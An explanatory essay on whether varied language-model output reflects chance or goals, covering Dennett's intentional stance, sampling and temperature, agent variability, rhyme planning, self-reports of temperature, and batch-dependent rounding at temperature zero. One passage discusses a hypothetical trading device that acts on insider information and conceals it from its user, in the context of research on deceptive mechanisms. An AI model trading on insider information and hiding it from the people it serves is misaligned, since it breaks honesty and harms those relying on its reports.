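# Random-looking AI output and the question of goals: how chance in language models differs from agency

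## Randomness, unpredictability, goals and agency

A language model is a computer program that continues a text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment), and in most uses a separate procedure then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers use such models to build assistants, and also agents that run commands and operate other software. Both often respond differently to the same request, and agents sometimes do things that neither their users nor their developers foresaw. People call this behaviour random or unpredictable, or say the AI has goals of its own. These descriptions mean different things, and philosophers of probability and of action drew most of the relevant distinctions long before language models existed.

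Suppose a user asks an assistant to free up space on a laptop, and the assistant deletes a folder of old installers. The user restores the laptop to its earlier state and repeats the request word for word. This time the assistant compresses the photo library instead. The user has now seen two runs, where a run is one complete execution of a model or agent on a given input. An onlooker says that the assistant has "unpredictable goals". This combines a claim about unpredictability with one about goals, and either could be true without the other.

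### Three senses of "random"

Whether something happened by chance depends on the process behind it, so the result alone is not enough to establish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* argues this with the example of two coins showing heads, one tossed fairly and the other placed heads up by someone. They look alike, but only the first landed heads by chance. A fair coin can also produce more than 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. Such a sequence is orderly enough to have a description shorter than itself, even though every toss in it happened by chance.

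"Random" can also describe the result, meaning that it has no pattern. In the mathematical version, a sequence is random if it has no short description. The philosopher Thomas Icard points out that a chance process may fail to produce anything random in this sense, and that it may be possible to get random objects without chance.

One such way is a procedure called the baker's transformation. It starts with a point in a square with sides of length 1, at horizontal position p and vertical position q. Each step stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts off the right half, and stacks it on top of the left half. This moves (p, q) to (2p, q/2) if p is below ½, and to (2p − 1, (1 + q)/2) otherwise. Suppose we record 0 whenever the point is in the left half of the square and 1 whenever it is in the right half. For almost every starting point, the record behaves exactly like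 a series of fair coin tosses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, although the rule fixes every step. Each step removes the first binary digit of p, so the record consists of the binary digits of the starting value of p.

A pseudo-random number generator is a program that computes a long, irregular-looking string of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same string. One widely used generator, the Mersenne Twister, repeats itself only after 2^19937 − 1 steps. Its output passes many statistical tests for randomness, but a short program plus the seed describes all of it, so in the strict sense it has a pattern. Language models normally use a generator of this kind to draw their tokens. The laptop assistant may therefore involve no chance at the moment of the draw, because a seed that nobody looked at already determines the generator's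 numbers.

Unpredictability is a relation between a process and someone trying to predict it. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, proposed that randomness is a special case of unpredictability. This fits much ordinary usage, but it makes randomness depend on the observer. Someone who has a generator's seed can predict its output perfectly, and nobody else can. The proposal also counts as random some processes that a computer could predict exactly if it had more precise measurements than anyone can make. A process can also involve chance and still be mostly predictable. If a coin is weighted to land heads 99 times in 100, every toss involves chance, but someone who always bets on heads will seldom lose.

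The onlooker's remark, then, may be quite right about unpredictability and still tell us more about the onlooker's information than about the assistant.

### What it takes to have a goal

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its physical state and the laws of nature. The design stance assumes that it will work as designed, which is how a person can look at an alarm clock and tell when it will ring. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Dennett illustrated this stance with a chess computer so complex that even its designers could no longer predict its moves from its program.

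A decade later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and argued that a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs and desires, and that having them consists of nothing more than being predictable in this way. Anyone can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact.

One objection to this view is that it gives everything goals. Dennett raised it with the example of the lectern in the lecture room, which could be described as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to remain there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but the desire adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the desire to match. Likewise, a goal that an onlooker assigns to the assistant after each run, to fit what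 it did, adds no predictive power.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a further requirement, which it calls unity. An animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes. They have the goal in common. A simple thermostat, by contrast, closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so saying that it "wants" the room at 65 degrees tells someone who understands the mechanism little more.

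On Dennett's account, chance inside a system does not by itself count against its having a goal. He wrote in 1971 that we can take the intentional stance towards a chess computer whether or not its operations are determinate, but that people sometimes give up the stance when it no longer helps them predict someone's behaviour well enough. These claims are compatible because a goal may narrow the options without determining which one is chosen. For example, nobody can predict a stock trader's exact purchases, but an observer may be very confident that the trader will not buy utilities today. The case for attributing a goal depends on how much assuming one improves predictions over guessing. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a formula.

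For many philosophers of action, successful prediction is not enough to establish agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception that equates agency with the capacity to act intentionally. The standard theory adds a causal account: an action is intentional if the agent's mental states, such as desires, beliefs and intentions, cause it in the right way and make it reasonable from the agent's point of view. The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like one described by the philosopher Donald Davidson. A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of another man on the rope, and the thought of letting go is so unnerving that the climber's grip loosens. The climber's mental state caused the movement that would carry it out, but loosening the grip was not something the climber did.

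Most defenders of the standard theory are realists about these mental states. They would require the assistant to have an internal state that represents the aim of freeing disk space and helps to produce the deletion. Behaving as if it had that aim would not be enough, so finding out whether it has such a state means examining its internal workings.

The theory has rivals, and they disagree about machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Barandiaran and colleagues with the view that even a bacterium is a minimal agent. It has no mental representations, but it has a goal of its own because it keeps itself in existence by regulating its exchanges with its surroundings. Present-day AI does not qualify on this view, because it has no metabolism to maintain. Other philosophers hold that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason. If they are right, even an action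 without a goal could be an exercise of agency.

The bacterium illustrates the distinction between intrinsic goals, which belong to the system itself, and attributed goals, which depend on how people interpret or use it. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) makes a similar distinction about meaning. A person who sees a dog in the yard has a thought about the dog, and is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because its reading is about temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer in this respect. On this view, drawing a token at random varies a model's output but is not a choice, because the draw involves neither weighing alternatives nor committing to one. The intentional stance is a way to predict a system's behavior and leaves open what the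 system is.

The point about sampling seems right insofar as drawing lots is not choosing. The wider argument is less secure. Keshet describes training as next-token prediction, with sampling used only afterwards, but developers now also train assistants by having them sample whole answers and rewarding the better ones. This weakens an argument based on how assistants learn, though it does not show that they have intrinsic goals. Keshet is also mainly concerned with moral responsibility, which requires more than having goals, since a dog after a bone has a goal but is not a moral agent.

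Dennett would not accept that the thermometer and the person differ in kind. In the 1981 paper, he imagines gradually adding to a thermostat, giving it an eye that can spot shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the job of choosing and buying fuel. The bare device could just as well have controlled the water level in a tank. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs it could do, until in practice only one interpretation of its internal states makes sense. At that point we say it has beliefs about heat and this room.

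### Five readings of "unpredictable goal"

The onlooker may have meant that the assistant has *a steady goal and pursues it by unpredictable actions*. If it aimed to free disk space both times but took different routes, the results should be much more alike than the steps. Dennett imagines someone overhearing a phone call in which a Mrs Gardner learns that a guest is coming to dinner and asks the caller to pick up some wine. The eavesdropper can predict that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle, without knowing how the driver will brake and steer on the way. Blocking a route is a better test than comparing results. If the user write-protects the installers and the assistant frees the space elsewhere, its behaviour is hard to explain without the goal.

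Or the assistant may have *a steady goal that the observer has not identified*. Perhaps it spares whichever files the user will probably need that day, and the second run fell on a Monday. The right hypothesis should then predict new runs, including runs unlike the ones that suggested it. Fitting old runs proves little, as the lectern example showed. Dennett observes that when a prediction about a person fails, we first revise our guesses about what the person knows or wants, and only later question the person's rationality. This habit usually serves us well with people, but it can lead us to keep attributing a mistaken goal to an assistant however many predictions fail. Two hypotheses may also predict equally well, in which case Dennett is prepared to say that both patterns are really there.

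A different claim is that *the goal changes from run to run*. The assistant might aim for disk space in one run and a tidy photo library in the other. If so, early steps should predict later ones within each run, and the assistant should work around obstacles to the same end, while the ends differ between runs. A realist would also want to find an internal difference that was present early and caused the later steps. The assistant's own account afterwards is weak evidence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a user tells a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10, reply only that it is done, and reveal the number some turns later. Suppose the software always takes the most likely token until the final answer and draws at random only then. Every run is in the same state up to that point, but the runs may name different numbers, so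 no run had a number of its own beforehand. Longer tasks leave more room for a real change of goal, because a token drawn early stays in the text that the model reads at every later step, and the rest of the run may follow from it. The prompt can also supply the goal, but Shkolnikov warns that assigning the model a role does not make that role's aims the model's own.

A system may also have *unpredictability itself as the aim*. A goalkeeper, for example, gains by having no habits that a penalty taker could learn. The mathematician Richard von Mises defined random sequences as those that no gambling system can exploit, and anyone with an opponent has a reason to want such a sequence. If a system has this aim, its behaviour should vary more when somebody benefits from predicting it and less when nobody does, and the system should correct any regularity that appears. A tossed coin is just as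 hard to predict, but it makes no such adjustments. In the laptop case, it is hard to see what being unpredictable would achieve.

Finally, there may be *no goal at all*. Shkolnikov imagines a device that tosses one coin to determine whether it trades on insider information and another to determine whether it admits this to the user. One time in four, it trades and keeps quiet. That looks like deceit, but nothing in the device selected silence for its effect on anyone, and weighting the coins to make this outcome more common would not change that. Without a goal, results should vary as widely as actions, the system should not look for another route when one is blocked, and hypotheses about its aims should predict its behavior no better than the bare probabilities of each action. Malfunctions belong here as well, since according to Dennett only the physical stance can predict a breakdown.

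This last reading can be true of part of a system's behavior. The assistant might well aim to free disk space while the random draw of a token alone determines whether it deletes the installers or the photos. The token drawn may even be one that the model rated unlikely. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of reading a preference into such an output "selection misattribution", and avoiding it requires knowing the scores the model gave each option before the draw.

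## One request run many times: sampling and temperature

A customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The shop's AI agent can look up orders, issue refunds and pass cases to staff. When a tester submits this message many times, the agent looks up the order first in most runs. In some it passes the case straight to a person, and in a few it asks the customer about the damage. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a similar support agent to trace where such differences come from.

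### From scores to a drawn token

Each time the agent calls its language model, the model receives a context, a single stretch of text containing the shop's instructions, the customer's message, the refund policy, the list of tools and whatever the model has already written in its reply. The network condenses the context into a list of numbers, h. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, w_i, learned in training. The network compares h with each w_i to give every token a raw score, or logit: z_i = w_i · h + b_i, where b_i is a constant for that token. The w's stay the same after training but h changes with the context, so a token can score high after one message and low after another.

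The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

T is the temperature. Suppose that only three continuations are in play, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and that each is a single token. (Real tool names usually take several tokens, in which case two runs part at the first one that differs.)

| Continuation | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
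| Look up the order | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Pass the case to a person | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Ask a question | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so looking up the order has probability 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. Only the gaps between logits matter, because the ratio of two probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j)/T). The logit for looking up the order is 1 higher than the logit for passing the case on, so looking up the order is 2.7 times as likely at T = 1, 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5 and 1.6 times as likely at T = 2. Temperature never changes which token is most likely. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the most likely token instead, though a deployed model's answers can still vary.

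To pick a token, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gets a number from a pseudo-random generator, and takes the token whose stretch contains that number. At T = 1, the stretch for looking up the order runs from 0 to 0.67, the one for passing the case to a person from 0.67 to 0.91, and the one for asking a question from 0.91 to 1. If the number is 0.85, the agent passes the case to a person. With the same request, logits and number, it would look up the order at T = 0.5 and ask a question at T = 2.

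Developers often remove unlikely tokens before the draw, since a large vocabulary contains many of them. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2 and T = 1, the first two continuations get 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps two of the three continuations at T = 1 and all three at T = 2.

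Given the same input and the same numerical conditions, a standard network performs the same operations in the same order, so Hydari and Iqbal warn against picturing the network itself as trying out random lines of thought. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer also sample that reasoning token by token, so two chains of reasoning may differ only because a different token was sampled early on.

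At each step, therefore, the network assigns probabilities to the agent's possible outputs based on what the customer wrote, and the decoder picks one using randomness unrelated to the customer's message. If the agent has a goal, we should look for it in those probabilities or in what the agent does after each possible draw.

### Repeating a run exactly

Hydari and Iqbal write the same model call in two ways. If the state of the random number generator isn't fixed, the output Y is a sample from a distribution, written Y ~ D(P(· | S)), where S is the state of the agent, P gives the model's token probabilities and D is the decoder. If the generator's state R is fixed as well as S, the output is Y = D(P(· | S), R), which has exactly one value.

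A sampled run can be repeated if two copies of the model have the same weights, context and decoder settings, and their random number generators start from the same seed. As long as the arithmetic is the same on both machines, both copies compute the same probabilities. The generators also produce the same number, so both decoders pick the same token. Each copy adds that token to its context and each generator advances by one draw, so the next token matches for the same reasons. Hydari and Iqbal provide code that does this with two copies of GPT-2, a small language model. Each copy samples 40 tokens at a temperature of 0.8, choosing each from the 50 most likely candidates, and the two texts should be identical on matching software.

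Replay helps a tester find what caused a difference, because the tester can keep the seed and change one thing. But the seed fixes only the sequence of random numbers, not the agent's decisions. If the customer writes "broken" instead of "cracked", the probabilities shift, and the same numbers may lead to different tokens. A tester who wants to know how the agent treats broken lids in general still needs many seeds.

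### From one token to a different outcome

Hydari and Iqbal formalize the loop in which an agent repeatedly calls its model. Before round r, the agent's state is S_r = (G, C_r, M_r, Tools_r, E_r). G is the user's goal, C_r the conversation so far, M_r memory and retrieved documents, Tools_r the available tools, and E_r the state of the surroundings, such as the order database and the clock. The model produces an output Y_r, which the agent's software parses into an action A_r. The surroundings return an observation O_r, and all of this goes into the next state, S_{r+1}. The only goal in this formalism is the user's, so it can describe the agent's whole trajectory without assuming the agent has its own goal.

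Two runs can produce identical text until the model names a tool. In one run, the draw selects the order lookup. The database returns a delivery date six days ago, and with that date and the refund policy in its context, the model now gives a refund a high probability. In the other, the draw selects the tool for passing on cases. The model enters "refund dispute" as the reason, the case joins a queue, and two days later a member of staff offers a replacement kettle. In an ordinary chat, the same small difference might have changed only the wording.

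Small chances of departing from the usual step also add up over a long task. An agent with a 95% chance of taking the usual step at each of 20 steps takes the usual path in only 36% of runs, since 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36. At 99% per step, it does so in 82% of runs. This calculation treats the steps as independent and counts every departure, however harmless. An agent that asks one unnecessary question and then issues the refund still reaches the usual result, so a tester who records only the steps will underestimate how consistent the agent's results are.

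Token sampling is only one of six layers at which Hydari and Iqbal locate variation. Applied to the kettle, they look like this:

| Layer | What might differ between two runs | What repeating it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The draw lands on another tool | The same seed, settings and context |
| Computation and serving | Other users' requests on the server slightly shift the logits | Control over the servers, which users of a hosted model usually lack |
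| Building the context | A search retrieves last year's refund policy | A saved copy of the context |
| Parsing and control software | A malformed tool call triggers a retry | The same rules, software version and timing |
| Tools and surroundings | The order database has changed | Recorded tool results |
| Business outcome | One run ends in a refund, another in a replacement | No direct control, since this layer accumulates the effects of the others |

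If one run ends in a refund and another in a replacement, we would have to rule out most of the explanations in the table before concluding that the agent wanted different things. For instance, an agent with the same aim in both runs could act differently because the database had changed.

### Whether drawing a token is choosing

Keshet's claim that drawing a token is not choosing belongs to a longer argument about moral responsibility, which runs as follows.

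1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. We blame a person for a deliberate lie, but not for harm done during an epileptic seizure.
2. That kind of agency requires mental states that have meaning for the agent itself, and the capacity to regard actions as one's own. Someone who intends to keep a promise can later recognise having broken it.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility. It consists in acting for reasons and controlling what one does, and it does not require actions to be uncaused.
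4. Language models have neither such states nor such a capacity.
5. Language models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The fourth premise covers sampling. Keshet argues that varied answers are not evidence of choice, because randomness makes the output less determined without adding an author who chooses it. This follows from the third premise, since if freedom never consisted in being unpredictable, a system cannot gain it by becoming less predictable. The draw also doesn't respond to reasons. In the kettle example, the generator would have produced 0.85 whether or not the customer was telling the truth.

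But showing that the random draw is not a choice leaves open whether anything like choosing happens while the network computes its scores. Someone who tosses a coin to decide between two restaurants has still chosen the two restaurants and chosen to toss. Keshet would also deny that the model is an agent at temperature zero, where there is no draw, so the argument depends on the other support for the fourth premise. That support is mainly the claims that the model manipulates symbols without understanding them and does not own its outputs.

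Keshet answers several objections, including one from functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, in a brain or in a machine. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs would not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists usually also care about the system's internal causal organisation, so this reply addresses a weaker version of their view.

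Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if it has causes, provided they are of the right kind, typically ones that respond to reasons. Keshet accepts this but says that statistical correlations, rather than reasons, govern a model's behaviour. This claim can be partly tested by changing the reasons given to an agent and seeing whether its actions change. Keshet also requires the system to recognise reasons as reasons, and it is hard to see how a test of behaviour alone could settle that. Keshet responds to the objection that models produce sophisticated moral arguments by saying that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

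Another reply is that the model reads each drawn token back, so one draw can affect the rest of the run, unlike an isolated coin toss. Once the agent has written the name of the tool for passing on cases, it goes on to write a reason for doing so. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) describes a similar effect in a short poem by Google's model Gemini. The rhyme that the model happened to produce in the first two lines became part of its context and helped cause the same type of rhyme in the lines that followed.

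An agent can have a course of action without being committed to it. If the ticket system rejected the case, the agent might email the support desk instead, or write an apology and stop. Both responses are consistent with the agent reading the token back.

### Writing towards a rhyme

Another reply to Keshet is that a model may determine part of a text before it samples the tokens leading up to it. Researchers have studied this most closely in rhyming verse. In 2025 a team at Anthropic, Claude's developer, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit".

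Jacopin (2026) summarises the team's findings in *Planning or Improvisation?*. The team broke the model's internal activity down into features, patterns that each tend to go with one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the line's final word, but only when the team did this at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The team found such features in only about half the poems it examined.

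A word planned in advance can keep the ending the same while the draws vary the words before it. In the secret-number game, by contrast, no number existed in any run until the final draw. Chance could still affect the planned ending, though, because two candidate words were active at the line break and a later draw could decide between them.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard that requires both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the planned word fits. Reading a future word from the network's activity is not enough to show planning, because a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 does not plan, yet its next outputs would also be easy to read from its activity.

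They tested this on open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. The largest model wrote "an" more than 80% of the time when it was correct, while the smallest ones always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely, so the model was using those features.

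Couplets gave a weaker result. When Hanna and Ameisen pushed the larger models towards a new rhyme, the models produced it about 40% of the time. But the words they wrote under this push made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did, so the models represented a rhyme in advance but did little to lead up to it.

Model size alone does not explain which models plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced a model's internal state at the line break with the state from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, up to 63% of the completed lines then took the other poem's rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, even though a simple classifier could identify the coming rhyme from the state at the line break in those models too. They relied instead on the last word of the first line.

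Jacopin found no sign of planning at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word there made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin thinks this limits how far the Anthropic result extends but doesn't refute it, partly because Jacopin had to search for features by a different method, which tends to find ones that make the model output a word immediately.

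More capable models may plan more. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a 2026 method for turning internal activity into readable text, produced a description of Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a line with "rabbit". Ma and Rui's comparison illustrates that a readout like this needs to be backed up by an intervention before one can conclude that the model uses the plan. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why training might matter. Next-token training always supplies the correct next word, so a model is penalized little for failing to plan for "an". Training on a model's own outputs makes it continue from its earlier words, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

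For models that do plan, "it draws one token after another" leaves out one cause of what they write. A plan to rhyme with "grab it" is a very modest goal that lasts for a single line. It doesn't show that the model owns its words in the way Keshet's second premise requires, but it does show that the same line of text can involve both random draws and a goal.

### Whether a model can tell its own temperature

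If a model were itself responsible for the variety in its answers, it might be expected to have some access to that variety. Temperature is a good test because it is a decoder setting that the network never receives as input. Comșa and Shanahan ran Gemini Pro 1.0 at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5. When they asked it to estimate its temperature, it mostly answered that it had none. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether the temperature was high or low. At the low setting it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low", and at the high setting it wrote a strange line about stampeding hordes and love and answered "high".

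They count this as introspection under a deliberately loose definition, which requires only that a report accurately describe an internal state that helped cause it. Here the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the judgement. By the same standard, they reject Gemini's account of how it composed a poem, which included the claim that it had read the poem aloud several times. They give examples but no success rate, and they note that the judgements are not always right.

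*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now report having a fever, and the fever caused the report, but reading a thermometer is not introspection. Song and colleagues propose that a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with equal or less computation.

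Researchers tested four models from OpenAI and Google at temperatures from 0 to 2, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and video game creatures called murlocs. The models nearly always said their temperature was high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judging their own sentences did no better than models judging each other's, and none did better than guessing.

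The models seem to have judged the style of the text, which any reader can do. So if an agent says after a surprising run that it was feeling adventurous, that isn't evidence that it had any access to the randomness behind the run.

### More variety without more response to reasons

Testing whether an agent responds to reasons requires changing the reasons. A tester could change a relevant detail of the kettle order, such as whether the return period has expired, and then an irrelevant one, such as the customer's name. Over many runs, the mix of actions should shift only when the relevant detail changes. Jia (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*.

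In the main test, each agent had to give one of six responses: option A, option B, veto, defer, recall an earlier commitment, or mark the output as invalid. Jia fixed the correct response to each change in advance and kept it out of the prompt. Some changes involved a decisive item, such as a reason, a memory or a veto, and others involved only an irrelevant cue. An agent's score is the share of decisive changes it followed correctly, minus the share of irrelevant changes after which it departed from its original response. A perfect agent scores 1, and one that never changes its answer scores 0. An agent that chose among the six at random, with equal probability, would score 1/6 − 5/6, or about −0.67.

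Jia compared a structured agent, which had modules for reasons, memory, vetoes and a record of itself, with a high-randomness agent that lacked these modules and sampled at a high temperature. Across 57,816 scored responses to seven collections of prompts, the structured agent scored higher in every collection, by at least 0.83 on the combined measure. In a separate run of 74,352 model calls, the high-randomness agent's actions were more varied in all seven collections, but this variety did not make the agent's actions follow reasons, memory or vetoes.

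This comparison changes two things at once, because the high-randomness agent also lacked the information it needed. Jia acknowledges the problem and relies more on other controls. One gave four open models the decisive information from a different event. Another drew actions at random, without regard to the event, in the same proportions as the structured agent's. Accuracy with the correct information was on average 0.90 higher than in the first control and 0.59 higher than in the second. Some difference was inevitable, since actions drawn without regard to an event cannot track what is decisive in it. The experiment is therefore useful mainly for measuring the size of the difference.

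The measure also helped predict success on a practical task. Jia gave six models 300 real reports of software bugs and asked them which files needed fixing. A statistical predictor that used the variety of each model's actions, its stated confidence and several other facts had a 0.873 probability of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Adding the new measure raised that probability to 0.935.

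Jia acknowledges that the six-response format is narrow, that the results cover only the prompts and models tested, and that finding the right file is not the same as repairing the bug. Jia also tried to match the agents for variety, but failed in the main experiments, where the smallest gap was 1.171 and the permitted gap was 0.15. A much smaller run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model achieved a close match, and accuracy in that run was 90% with the decisive information and 32.5% without it. Jia does not claim that the models are agents or that their written reasoning causes their actions.

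Another result suggests caution about the word "reasons". In a simplified version of the test, two models chose correctly every time when given only the decisive item, though that item more or less named the correct action. When Jia swapped in an item from another event, GPT-5.4 mini followed it in 96% of cases and Qwen3-Max in 53%. In the shop example, this would be like refusing the refund because of a note in another customer's file. GPT-5.4 mini's actions depended heavily on the text it received, but rarely on whether that text was relevant to the case.

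## Different answers at temperature zero: rounding error and serving faults

At temperature zero, the decoder always takes the token with the highest logit, so it draws nothing at random and the seed has no effect. The same model may still give different replies to the same message. The usual cause is rounding error in the arithmetic that produces the logits, though occasionally it is a fault in the software that runs the model.

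### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store a network's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. If a result needs more digits than the format has, the computer rounds it. So (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. The first step rounds away the 0.1 because it is so small compared with 1e20. But 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1, because the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added.

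This example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. In another example, a short program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the program gets 102 different totals.

Language models are especially prone to rounding error because they often run in the bfloat16 format, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that bfloat16 stores 1.00012 as exactly 1. Each logit is also a sum of many products, and the layers before it compute many more such sums.

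### How other people's requests affect the sum

A server groups waiting requests into a batch and processes them together. Small programs called kernels do the arithmetic on a chip whose many cores work at the same time. Suppose the number format keeps three significant digits and one of the sums for a request is 1,000 + 4 + 4. If the batch is large enough to keep every core busy, a single core can do the whole sum from left to right. It gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, adds the second 4, and rounds to 1,000 again. If the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits the sum between two of them. One takes the 1,000 and the other adds 4 + 4 to get 8. Adding these gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The same request can therefore produce a different sum depending on how many other requests are in the batch.

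A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. Most kernels in ordinary use are not batch-invariant. Server load changes from moment to moment, so a repeated request will often be processed in a batch of a different size.

Yuan and colleagues give a different and more common explanation, based on parallel threads. In their account, cores add their contributions to a shared total as they finish, which happens in an unpredictable order, so the order of addition varies. Some kernels do work this way, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that language models normally use none of them to generate text, because programmers have found efficient ways to combine the cores' results in a fixed order. To check this, the lab multiplied the same two large matrices on a graphics chip a thousand times and got exactly the same result every time, although many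 cores were working in parallel. The server would also compute identical logits if it were given exactly the same batch.

The cause affects whether the variation counts as chance. If cores raced each other, repeating a run would require controlling tiny timing differences inside the chip, whereas if the batch is responsible, a complete record of what the server was processing would in principle be enough. In the first section's terms, the output is then unpredictable to the user, who cannot see the other requests, but it need not involve chance.

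Caching can cause differences even without other users' requests. Servers save intermediate results for text they have already processed. Reusing these results changes how many tokens the kernels handle at once, which can change how the sums are grouped. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this effect by sending requests one at a time, so that no other user's request can interfere.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

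Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the most likely token is usually much more probable than any other. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show where two answers to the same question diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have".

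The first gap, 49.75% to 43.91%, is small enough to be a rounding error. It corresponds to a difference of 0.125 between the logits, which is the step size of bfloat16 for numbers between 16 and 32. For logits of that size, a single rounding step can turn a tie into a lead of almost six percentage points. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, 2026) compared runs in different number formats and likewise found that whether a token changed depended mainly on the gap between the top two logits. The amount of error built up in earlier layers did not distinguish the steps where the token changed from those where it stayed the same.

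Once one token differs, the two runs have different contexts and can diverge further. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports that processing prompts in batches of four, rather than singly, changed 104 of 150 outputs within 128 tokens. Larger batches do not always cause more change. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt in which a batch of eight identical prompts changed the output from token 58 onwards, while batches of 32 and 128 gave the same output as running the prompt alone.

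A model's text can change without changing its final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems, or 2.5%. The effect can be larger when a model reasons at length before answering. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Its accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With so few problems, each is worth more than 3 points, but the deviation fell to zero when the team used a more precise number format.

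### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City", both of which are true. The larger group must have split repeatedly at later near-ties, since 8 runs cannot account for 80 different answers.

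The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the load. For instance, such a kernel always cuts 1,000 items into pieces of 256, with a shorter piece at the end, instead of dividing them evenly among however many cores are free. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

That is strong evidence about the cause, because if anything else had been producing the variety, such as racing threads or a hidden random draw, some of it should have remained. The model gave Queens and New York City nearly equal probability at that point, and something unrelated to Feynman determined which one it produced. The result therefore also rules out saying that the model "felt like" answering Queens in some runs and New York City in others.

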